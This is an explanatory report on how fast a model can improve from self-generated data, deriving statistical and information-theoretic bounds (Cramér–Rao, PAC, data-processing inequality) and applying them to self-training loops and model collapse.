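# How fast a learner can improve from its own generated data: what sample-complexity bounds allow

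## The question and the terms it needs

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data that the model itself produced. It has become common for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The research on it is extensive and recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026. Some researchers expect models trained on their own output to get worse, while others report large gains. Sample-complexity theory, the part of statistics that studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability, offers a way to judge such claims by calculation.

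One test case is a language model that writes a million solutions to mathematics problems, trains on them, and repeats the cycle every week. How fast can it improve?

Real systems come close to this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model named R1-Zero that was trained for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Whether the weekly loop could do as well depends on details the claim leaves out.

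### Models, samples and training

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

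An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Sampling from the model means drawing tokens one at a time according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. The million solutions are a sample in the ordinary statistical sense, drawn from the model's own distribution.

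Training a language model means estimating its parameters from data. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The usual rule for language models picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the training data most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the examples. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this rule to predicting the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large pretrained model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by calendar facts and scraps of web pages.

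Reinforcement learning, a later stage, needs no text to imitate. The model makes attempts, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. For R1-Zero, a program compared the final answer with a known one or ran the code against tests. Each attempt's weight was its reward minus the average reward of the 16 attempts at that question, divided by the standard deviation of those 16 rewards. Counting only the correctness reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and give training no direction.

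Which of the two rules the model uses matters a good deal for the weekly loop. Suppose the model's pass rate, the probability that one attempt is judged correct, is 30%, and that the judging is perfect. Then about 300,000 of the million solutions are right and 700,000 are wrong. If the model trains on all of them by the first rule, the best-fitting model still has a pass rate of 30%.

### Measuring error and information

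Suppose an engineer does not know that the pass rate is 30% and wants to estimate it. She runs the model on 100 problems and counts 35 successes. Her estimate is 35%, so her error is 5 percentage points.

A different set of 100 problems would give her another estimate. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. Here it is $0.3 \times 0.7 / 100 = 0.0021$, and its square root, the typical size of the scatter, is about 0.046. With 10,000 problems, the typical scatter would be about 0.0046.

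Bias is the part of the error that remains however many problems she runs. If her marking scheme accepts one wrong solution in ten, the average estimate is $0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.37$, so the bias is 0.07. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. With the faulty marking, it is about 0.0072 at 100 problems and 0.0049 at 10,000, and it never falls below 0.0049.

By the same arithmetic, a million of the model's own solutions, if marked correctly, are enough to estimate its pass rate to within about 0.0005. This estimate describes how the model already performs, not how much it can improve.

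Entropy measures uncertainty, or variety, in bits. One bit is the information gained from learning the outcome of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a set of outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$. A model that gives four answers to a question with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits on that question. If further training leaves it with only the first answer, the entropy drops to zero.

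Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of another. If a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, its correctness has one bit of entropy. If a judge gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, about 0.47 bits remain after the verdict, so the verdict and the truth have 0.53 bits of mutual information. A judge who decides by coin toss provides no information about the truth, even after a million tosses.

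### Kinds of loop

A loop of this sort runs in generations, with each model producing data that the next model trains on. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, a 2023 paper, describes each generation's training set as containing up to three kinds of data: the original real data, fresh real data, and generated data from the current and earlier generations. Most disagreement over terms concerns how these combine.

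Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare two training arrangements, replacement and accumulation. Each generation trains only on the previous generation's output under replacement, but on the original data and everything generated since under accumulation. Papers on image generators add other arrangements. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls replacement the fully synthetic loop, and uses "synthetic augmentation loop" for training on a fixed real data set plus the newest generated one. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) adds a fresh data loop, in which new real examples arrive every generation, and reports an earlier experimental finding that only this loop avoided degradation.

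A single percentage may not show how the arrangements differ. The table follows a chain that starts from a million real examples. Under replacement, augmentation and accumulation, every generation adds a million generated examples. In the last row, each later generation trains on 900,000 generated examples and 100,000 new real ones.

| Arrangement | Training set of the tenth model | Real share | Real examples used by the chain so far |
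|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 million generated | 0% | 1 million |
| Synthetic augmentation | 1 million real, 1 million generated | 50% | 1 million |
| Accumulation | 1 million real, 9 million generated | 10% | 1 million |
| Mixing with fresh data | 100,000 new real, 900,000 generated | 10% | 1.9 million |

Accumulation and fresh mixing have the same share of real data in the tenth generation, but only fresh mixing has added new information about the world since the first generation.

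Selection by a verifier can be added to any of these. A verifier is anything that judges a model's output, such as a proof checker, a unit test, the rules of a game, a person or another model. An early and much-copied example is the loop in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the reasoning that ends in the correct answer goes into a training set. The original model is trained on that set, and the improved model starts the next round. *STaR* reports that this loop stalls once the model solves no new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the training set. To address this, the method gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it reason backwards, and keeps the result as if there had been no hint.

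In a closed loop, a model trains on its own output with no new data, test, reward or other outside signal. In an open loop, an outside signal has first selected, scored or corrected that output. A loop also stops being closed when fresh data is mixed in, even if nobody judges the output. STaR is an open loop, though it is sometimes taken for a model that improves unaided. The model generated its own reasoning, but the answer key to the 9,741 training questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, came from outside.

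Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state the condition in terms of mutual information. A signal opens the loop if it carries information about the task beyond what the data already contain. Sampling randomness alone does not meet this condition, because it produces varied attempts but something else has to tell the good ones from the bad. A judge that changes along with the model can also fail to meet it. In unfinished work that they describe without figures, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own verdicts about a fixed set of responses, and it accepted fewer and fewer of them until it rejected almost everything.

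Two recent surveys use "closed loop" differently from this report. For Chen and colleagues, it means that no person reviews the changes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an automated cycle of data collection, selection and training, and explicitly allows outside verifiers and teacher models. An unattended loop around a proof checker is therefore closed by both surveys' definitions but open in this report's sense, because information can enter through the checker.

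Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety over generations of training on generated data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight versions of this definition across 28 papers. The version used can determine whether a result counts as collapse. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen at all, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disputed the label because the error had stopped rising.

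### What "improve" can mean

"Improve" is similarly ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes more confusion because a limit on one kind of improvement need not limit the others.

In the sense closest to estimation theory, a model improves when its parameters move closer to their true values. Many settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour, so in practice researchers compare the model's distribution with the real one by measuring the model's average loss on real data it has not seen.

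In the everyday sense, a model improves when it scores better on a task, which can happen without improvement in the first sense. For example, a model that answers every question on a test correctly with probability 0.4, and gives each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, scores 40% on average. Training it, with no outside help, to always give the answer it rates most likely raises its score to 100%. This training adds no new information about the world, so the higher score is consistent with a theorem that a closed loop cannot gain information. If the aim had been to reproduce how people answer, and people's answers really split 40/20/20/20, the same training would have moved the model away from the true distribution.

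This example is favourable, because if the right answer had been one of those with probability 0.2, the score would have fallen from 20% to zero. A model's consistency with its own output is also not evidence that it has improved. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), closed self-training perfectly fitted the evidence it had accepted, but its accuracy on outside tests stayed nearly flat. Two loops with an independent check finished 0.45 and 0.46 higher, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

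In the third sense, each cycle brings a larger gain than the last, or the same gain in less time. Claims of rapid self-improvement usually depend on this sense, though the evidence offered for them is often a rising score. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tried to separate rising scores from accelerating improvement. A small model wrote short text-editing programs, an exact checker picked out the correct ones, and the model trained on those. On the easier tasks, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. On the harder tasks, it rose by 3.2 points and then 3.9.

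Whether training improved the score depended on how many attempts the model had. In all four training runs, the trained model beat the original at eight attempts per task and lost to it at 64. Strozzi concludes that training had made good programs more frequent without extending the range of programs the model could produce. One small model and four runs are weak evidence for a general rule, and the paper cites other, longer reinforcement-learning experiments that found the opposite.

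### The numbers a calculation needs

The opening claim supplies two numbers, a million solutions and a week. An estimate of speed needs six inputs.

- Data per cycle. What counts is the number of examples that enter training, after any selection, and how different they are. A thousand solutions to each of a thousand problems make a much narrower sample than one solution to each of a million.
- The share of real data, and whether those real examples are new or the same ones again. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) gives the real data a weight of its own in each generation's mixture, beside a weight for the output of every earlier model.
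- Information per judgement. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome was easy to predict.
- The error rate of the judge. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) defines a blind-spot rate, the share of a model's genuine errors that the verifier accepts. At a rate of 5%, the 700,000 wrong solutions in the example would put 35,000 errors into the training set. If the verifier accepts all the right solutions as well, about one accepted solution in ten is wrong.
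- Coverage, the probability that the model gives to good answers before training. If a good answer has one chance in a thousand, 16 attempts will all miss it 98% of the time.
- Time per cycle, including the time to collect judgements and to test the new model. For Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step. For the same company's coding model Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a new version as often as every five hours, with users' reactions as the reward. The gains they publish are modest: the measure of edits that stay in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They do not say how many cycles that took.

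## Work out what fresh data would allow

The natural baseline for a self-training loop is the same learner trained on fresh, independent examples from the real source. If the weekly loop used a million fresh examples instead of a million of the model's own solutions, statistical theory would limit how fast the model's error could fall. Anyone who claims that self-generated data does better has to explain why. The limits are easiest to derive for a single unknown number, such as the probability that a coin lands heads.

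### One unknown number

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability of observing $x$ when the unknown number is $\theta$. The score, $s(x) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\log p_\theta(x)$, measures how sharply the probability of $x$ changes with $\theta$. Its average is zero, and its average square is the Fisher information $I(\theta)$, which measures how much information one observation provides about $\theta$ on average.

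For a coin with probability $p$ of heads, the score is $1/p$ after heads and $-1/(1-p)$ after tails, so

$$I(p) = p \cdot \frac{1}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

One flip of a fair coin carries 4 units of Fisher information about the probability of heads, and one flip of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time carries about 101. The scores of independent observations are uncorrelated, so $n$ observations carry $n$ times the Fisher information of one.

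Now take any unbiased estimator $T$, one whose average equals $\theta$ whatever $\theta$ is. Written out for the whole data set, $\sum_x T(x)\,p_\theta(x) = \theta$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $\sum_x T(x)\,s(x)\,p_\theta(x) = 1$. Since the score averages zero, the left side is the covariance of $T$ and the score. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a squared covariance never exceeds the product of the two variances, and the variance of the score is $nI(\theta)$. Therefore

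$$\mathrm{Var}(T) \ge \frac{1}{n\,I(\theta)}$$

This is the Cramér–Rao bound, which Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao published in the 1940s. For the coin, the bound is $p(1-p)/n$. The share of heads has exactly this variance, so no unbiased rule can have a lower one. Near $p = 0.5$ the variance is about $0.25/n$, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 flips. Making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many flips, or about 250,000.

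The derivation assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$. Without that smoothness, the error can shrink faster. For example, if $n$ observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown $\theta$, the largest one estimates $\theta$ with an error of order $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Bias and prior knowledge

This result applies only to unbiased rules. A rule that ignores the data and always answers 0.5 is biased, but it has no variance and is exactly right when the coin is fair. *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024) gives the form of the bound that covers biased rules. If the average answer is $\gamma(\theta)$, the variance is at least $\gamma'(\theta)^2 / (nI(\theta))$. For the constant rule, $\gamma' = 0$, so the bound is zero. A limit on every rule therefore has to cover many values of $\theta$ together, because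 a rule can always do well at one value by luck.

The van Trees inequality, from Harry Van Trees's 1968 textbook, averages over $\theta$ using a prior, a probability density $q(\theta)$ that expresses what the learner knows before seeing data. For any estimator, biased or not,

$$\text{average squared error} \ge \frac{1}{n\,\bar I + J}, \qquad J = \int \frac{q'(\theta)^2}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Here $\bar I$ is the Fisher information averaged over the prior, and $J$ is the information in the prior. The proof repeats the Cauchy–Schwarz step, using the joint score of the data and the prior instead of the score of the data alone. The two parts of the joint score are uncorrelated, so their information adds. The prior density must fall to zero at the ends of its range.

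The inequality expresses prior knowledge and data in the same units. A bell-shaped prior with standard deviation $\tau$ has $J = 1/\tau^2$. Someone who knows that a coin is fair to within about 0.1 therefore has 100 units of information, equivalent to 25 flips. If she knows it to within 0.01, her knowledge is equivalent to 2,500 flips, and another 2,500 flips will reduce her error by only 29%.

With little data, the classical inequality is loose. Suppose $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the data carry a total information $I$. The best bound of the classical kind is then $1/(I + \pi^2)$. With no data, the safest guess is 0, which risks a squared error of 1, but this bound is only 0.10. Young (2026), in *The augmented van Trees inequality*, derives a simple alternative, $1/(\sqrt{I}+1)^2$, which equals exactly 1 when there are no data. It is the stronger bound only while $I$ is below about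 20. For large data sets the two bounds are nearly equal, differing by about 2% at $I = 10{,}000$.

### Many unknown numbers

When there are $d$ parameters, each has its own score $s_i$, and the Fisher information becomes a $d \times d$ matrix whose entries are the averages of $s_i s_j$. The inverse of this matrix, divided by $n$, is a lower bound on the covariance matrix of any unbiased estimator. The expected sum of squared errors over all parameters is therefore at least the trace of the inverse (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by $n$.

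The inverse accounts for parameters that have similar effects on the data. If two parameters each have one unit of information and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, each diagonal entry of the inverse is $1/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 5.3$. Learning either parameter then takes over five times as much data as it would if the other were known.

Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science give a matching large-sample result that also covers biased estimators. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case total squared error approaches $1/n$ times the trace of the inverse Fisher information matrix, taken at the parameter value where that trace is largest. If each of $d$ parameters has one unit of information and none overlap, this equals $d/n$. With a thousand such parameters, it takes 100,000 examples to bring the total squared error down to 0.01.

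### Telling two possibilities apart

The minimax loss is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. Lucien Le Cam found a way to bound it from below without derivatives. The method uses two possible truths far enough apart that no single estimate is close to both. Anyone with an accurate estimator could then tell which one holds by checking which is nearer to the estimate. So if no test on the data can reliably tell the two apart, no estimator can be accurate under both.

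For two equally likely hypotheses, the best such test has error $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to the same event. *Lecture 7* (Han, 2021) requires the two truths to be separated, meaning that the losses of any estimate under the two truths add up to at least some $\Delta$. The worst-case loss is then at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$.

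Suppose one coin has a 49% chance of heads and another has 51%. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for many flips, so statisticians usually bound it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities under the two hypotheses. KL divergence adds up over independent observations. For these coins it is about 0.0008 nats per flip, or 0.5 for 625 flips. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}$ for a divergence $D$, the total variation is then at most 0.5, so the best test to tell the coins apart errs at least 25% of the time. Therefore no estimator, biased or not, can be less than 0.01 from the truth more than 75% of the time for both coins.

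The method gives the right scaling but loose constants. At 2,500 flips, Pinsker's inequality gives only $\mathrm{TV} \le 1$, which is always true. Scarlett's *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* also lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, which still gives a testing error of at least 3.5%. A direct calculation puts the actual error at about 16%.

### A distribution over many symbols

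A language model has to learn far more than one probability, since its vocabulary may hold 50,000 tokens. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) bounds the minimax loss for estimating the probabilities of $k$ symbols from $n$ real samples. This loss is at most $(1 - 1/k)/n$ when measured as the sum of squared differences between the estimated and true probabilities, and at most $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$ when measured as the sum of absolute differences. Once $n$ is at least $k/4$, the paper's lower bounds depend on $k$ and $n$ in the same way, but their constants are smaller by factors of about 512 and 64, respectively.

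With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10,000 samples, the expected squared error is at most 0.0001, but the bound on the sum of absolute differences is about 2.2. That sum can never exceed 2, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 5 million samples of what follows one fixed piece of text, and no training set has that many continuations of every text. Language models can only work by carrying over what they learn from one context to another, which a table of separate frequencies for each context does not do.

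Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its log-loss, the average of minus the log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The excess over the lowest possible log-loss is a KL divergence. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, show that its best worst-case average for $k$ symbols, estimated from $n$ samples, is of order $(k-1)/n$. van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, show that keeping the failure probability to $\delta$ adds a term of order $\ln k \ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 50,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.001$, this adds about 75 to a numerator of at least 50,000.

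### Learning to classify

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, concerns yes-or-no classification. The learner receives correctly labeled examples, and the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. The learner must produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. This must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples.

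The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A class of rules of the form "yes above some threshold" has VC dimension 1, since no threshold can label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two results from 1989 into a lower bound on the number of examples $m$:

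$$m \ge \max\left\{\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}$$

The bound holds for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8 and $\delta$ up to 1/100. With $d_{\mathrm{VC}} = 1{,}000$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.01, the first term, which grows with the VC dimension, is about 3,100, and the second, which grows with the required confidence, is about 460.

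The proof uses a deliberately difficult distribution, which is given in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). One common point has probability $1 - 4\varepsilon$, and $d$ rare points share the remaining $4\varepsilon$ equally. The class allows every labelling of the rare points, so a learner can only guess the label of a rare point it has not seen, and is wrong half the time. To bring its average error down to $\varepsilon$, it must see half of the rare points. With 1,000 rare points and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one example in 25 is rare, and seeing half of the rare points takes about 17,300 examples.

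For decades the best general upper bounds exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke removed the gap with a learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping subsets of the data and takes their majority vote. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed is therefore $(d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes twice the data, rather than four times as with the coin, because the labels contain no noise, so a single counterexample eliminates a wrong rule.

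If the labels are noisy, or no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only aim for an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule's. The number of examples needed then grows as $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ again takes four times the data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that, in this harder setting, choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data is optimal up to constant factors.

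### Why each further sample adds less

Errors in different units are hard to compare, but information can be measured in bits for any problem. After $n$ flips of a coin, the uncertainty about its bias is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ wide. The flips have in effect picked out one of about $\sqrt{n}$ distinguishable values, which takes $\log_2 \sqrt{n} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. For a model with $d$ parameters, $n$ samples give about $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits of information about the parameters.

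Polyanskiy and Wu give the precise version. For the prior that makes the data most informative, the mutual information between the parameters and $n$ samples is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \log_2\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1)$$

where $\det I(\theta)$ is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and $o(1)$ is a remainder that vanishes as $n$ grows. The result needs a regular model: a fixed number of parameters, a smooth dependence on them, and a bounded Fisher information that changes continuously. For the coin, it gives 4.6 bits after a thousand flips and 9.6 bits after a million. The million flips of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits, but nearly all of that is noise that reveals nothing about the coin.

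Every doubling of the data adds half a bit per parameter, whether from one thousand examples to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. After $n$ examples, the next one adds about $d/(2n)$ nats, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Polyanskiy and Wu also prove, for any prior and with no smoothness assumptions, that an independent sample never adds more information than the one before it.

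They link this decline to prediction. For a given prior, the information the next sample carries about the parameters equals the smallest average excess log-loss that any predictor could achieve on that sample. A learner that predicts almost perfectly therefore has almost nothing left to learn from more data of the same kind. In a regular model, both quantities fall as $1/n$.

### From data to speed

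To turn these results into speed, suppose that the error falls as a power of the amount of data, $\text{error} = C\,n^{-a}$. For the standard error of a regular parameter, $a = 1/2$. For squared error and excess log-loss, $a = 1$. If fresh examples arrive at a rate $r(t)$ and the learner holds $n(t)$ of them so far, differentiating the logarithm of the error gives

$$\text{relative speed of improvement} = a\,\frac{r(t)}{n(t)}$$

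How fast the learner improves depends on how quickly new data arrives relative to how much it already has. If data arrives at a steady rate, the sample size $n$ grows in proportion to time and the standard error falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the amount arriving per unit of time grows exponentially at rate $g$, the total eventually grows at the same rate, and the standard error then falls exponentially at rate $g/2$.

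| Flow of fresh examples | Standard error at time $t$ | Further time needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ | three times the time already spent |
| Growing in proportion to time | proportional to $1/t$ | as long as the time already spent |
| Growing exponentially at rate $g$ | proportional to $e^{-gt/2}$ | always $2\ln 2/g$ |

If a learner received a million fresh examples every week, the second week's data would cut the standard error by 29%, the eleventh week's by 4.7% and the hundred-and-first week's by 0.5%. If the weekly supply doubled every year, the error would halve every two years. To halve the error every month, the supply would have to quadruple every month, and after a year it would be almost 17 million times its starting value.

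Even if its data grows exponentially, a learner improves only at a constant relative rate. For that rate to keep rising, the data would have to grow faster than exponentially.

What the learner has already learned counts towards the stock. If a model's pretraining was equivalent to 100 million relevant examples, a first week with a million new ones lowers the standard error by only 0.5%. On a narrow task that the pretraining data barely touched, the relevant stock may be a few thousand examples, and the same week could bring a very large gain. The formula therefore predicts fast early improvement on a new task, but extrapolating it in a straight line would overstate later gains, because the same amount of new data reduces the error less as the stock grows.

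### How far the bounds reach

Worst-case limits can overstate how much data an ordinary problem needs. The figure of 2,500 flips applies to a coin whose probability of heads is near 0.5, while a coin that lands heads 99% of the time needs only 99 flips for the same standard error. The PAC bound can overstate the need even more, because its hard distribution spreads the rare cases as thinly as possible. If the examples in practice came from only ten distinct points, a learner would need to see just those ten, however large the VC dimension of its class.

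For regular models, however, this objection has little force. Gassiat and Stoltz apply the van Trees inequality to a prior concentrated within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{n}$ around a single parameter value. In large samples, the resulting limit for that neighbourhood is close to the Cramér–Rao limit at that value. A learner that already knows the answer to within several standard errors still cannot do appreciably better throughout the neighbourhood. A good prior saves the learner the data it would have needed to gain the same information, but the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate still applies after that. A learner that chooses its own questions can beat the rate, because all these results assume that it takes examples as they come.

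Large neural networks can also fail to meet the assumptions, since they can have more parameters than training examples. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a million training texts of 1,000 tokens each, the formula $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ would give about 100,000 bits of information per text. But 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 15,600 bits. The formula holds when $n$ is large for a fixed $d$, and here $d$ is 10,000 times $n$.

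If only the sum of two parameters affects the model's output, the Fisher information matrix in the Cramér–Rao bound has no inverse, and no amount of data can determine either parameter separately. A learner can still estimate the sum accurately, which is all it needs for prediction. So the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data a network needs. The relevant count is the number of directions in parameter space that noticeably change the output, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it in advance.

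A different approach assumes only that the unknown function is smooth, without counting parameters. Young studies how to estimate such a function at one point from $n$ noisy measurements. With smoothness $\beta$ and $D$ input variables, the best worst-case squared error falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + D)}$. For $\beta = 2$ and a single input, the exponent is 0.8, close to the value of 1 for a regular model. With ten inputs it is about 0.29, so halving the squared error takes about 11 times the data. With a hundred inputs, it takes about 67 million times the data.

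Measured exponents for language models lie towards the slow end. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 400 models. They found that the part of the log-loss that more data can remove varies roughly inversely with the 0.28 power of the number of training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the results in 2024 and put the exponent at about 0.37. Halving this part of the loss would take about 12 times the data by the first estimate and 6.5 times by the second, compared with twice the data for a regular model.

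These exponents describe particular architectures and training methods, so a better method could improve on them, whereas no method can beat the Cramér–Rao limit for a regular parameter. They are still the more realistic input for a forecast about current kinds of systems. If the stock of fresh data doubled every year, a regular model would halve its excess log-loss every year. With an exponent of 0.28, each halving would take about three and a half years.

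## Find where new information enters the loop

The bounds on fresh data do not apply to solutions that a model writes itself, because those solutions come from the model and not from the world. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what they can add. Applying it to a real loop means tracing every route by which facts about the task can reach the training set.

### The data-processing inequality

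Three random quantities form a Markov chain, written $X \to Y \to Z$, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. A scene, a photograph of it and a photocopy of the photograph form such a chain. The inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The photocopy cannot reveal more about the scene than the photograph does.

The proof uses the chain rule, which counts the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $X$ in either order:

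$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

In a Markov chain $X \to Y \to Z$, $Z$ adds no information about $X$ once $Y$ is known, so $I(X;Z \mid Y) = 0$, where the vertical bar means "given". Therefore $I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y \mid Z)$, and since mutual information is never negative, $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The subtracted term is the loss, which is the information $Y$ would still add about $X$ once $Z$ is known.

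Self-training makes the chain longer. The truth $X$ produces real data $D$, which trains a model $M_1$, which generates data $G_1$, which trains the next model $M_2$. Applying the inequality at each link gives

$$I(X;M_2) \le I(X;G_1) \le I(X;M_1) \le I(X;D)$$

The truth here means whatever the learner is trying to find out, such as a coin's bias or which answers are correct. Training and sampling also use random numbers, but these are independent of the truth and add no information about it. Unlike the Cramér–Rao bound, the result requires no smoothness assumptions and holds for a model of any size. It allows the information to stay constant, so it does not by itself imply collapse.

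This chain describes replacement. If the second model also trains on the original data, its limit is $I(X;D)$ instead of $I(X;M_1)$, so it can recover information that the first model may have missed. Under accumulation, a model can therefore contain more information about $X$ than its predecessor without any new input, but never more than the original data contained.

### A million flips from a hundred

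Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. She models it as a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads and uses the model to generate a million flips. About 600,000 come up heads, and she fits a second model to the million flips.

If she treats the generated flips as real, the standard error of her new estimate is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0005$. Her estimate is then about 200 standard errors from 0.5, the value for a fair coin. Yet a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in about 6% of sets of 100 flips.

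The first estimate has a variance of about $0.24/100 = 0.0024$ around the true bias, and the second has a further variance of 0.00000024 around the first. Added together, these give the second estimate a standard error of 0.049, the same as before to three decimal places. The figure of 0.0005 is correct as a measure of how far the second estimate typically falls from the first, but it doesn't measure the error of either estimate relative to the coin's true bias.

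The large-sample formula for regular models gives about 2.9 bits of information about the bias from 100 real flips. A million generated flips carry at most the same 2.9 bits, whereas a million real flips would carry 9.6. Another 100 real flips would lower the standard error to about 0.035, which no number of generated flips can do.

### When a loop is open

Li and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, apply the inequality to language models. Their formal condition for a closed pipeline is $P(Z \mid X, D) = P(Z \mid D)$, where $Z$ is the trained model. In words, the training procedure has no access to the truth except through the data. They then add an outside signal $S$, such as a verifier's verdicts. The model now depends on the truth through $D$ and $S$ together, so

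$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

They call the pipeline open if the last term is positive. For a single turn of the loop, from model $Z_t$ to model $Z_{t+1}$, the same reasoning gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The two formulas can give different results for a frozen judge, which the paper lists among outside signals. If the judge is an unchanged copy of the first model, everything it learned came from $D$, so it adds no information under the first formula. But a later model may have lost some of that information, and under the second formula the judge can restore it. Such a judge can slow or repair a decline, but it cannot add information that the original data lacked.

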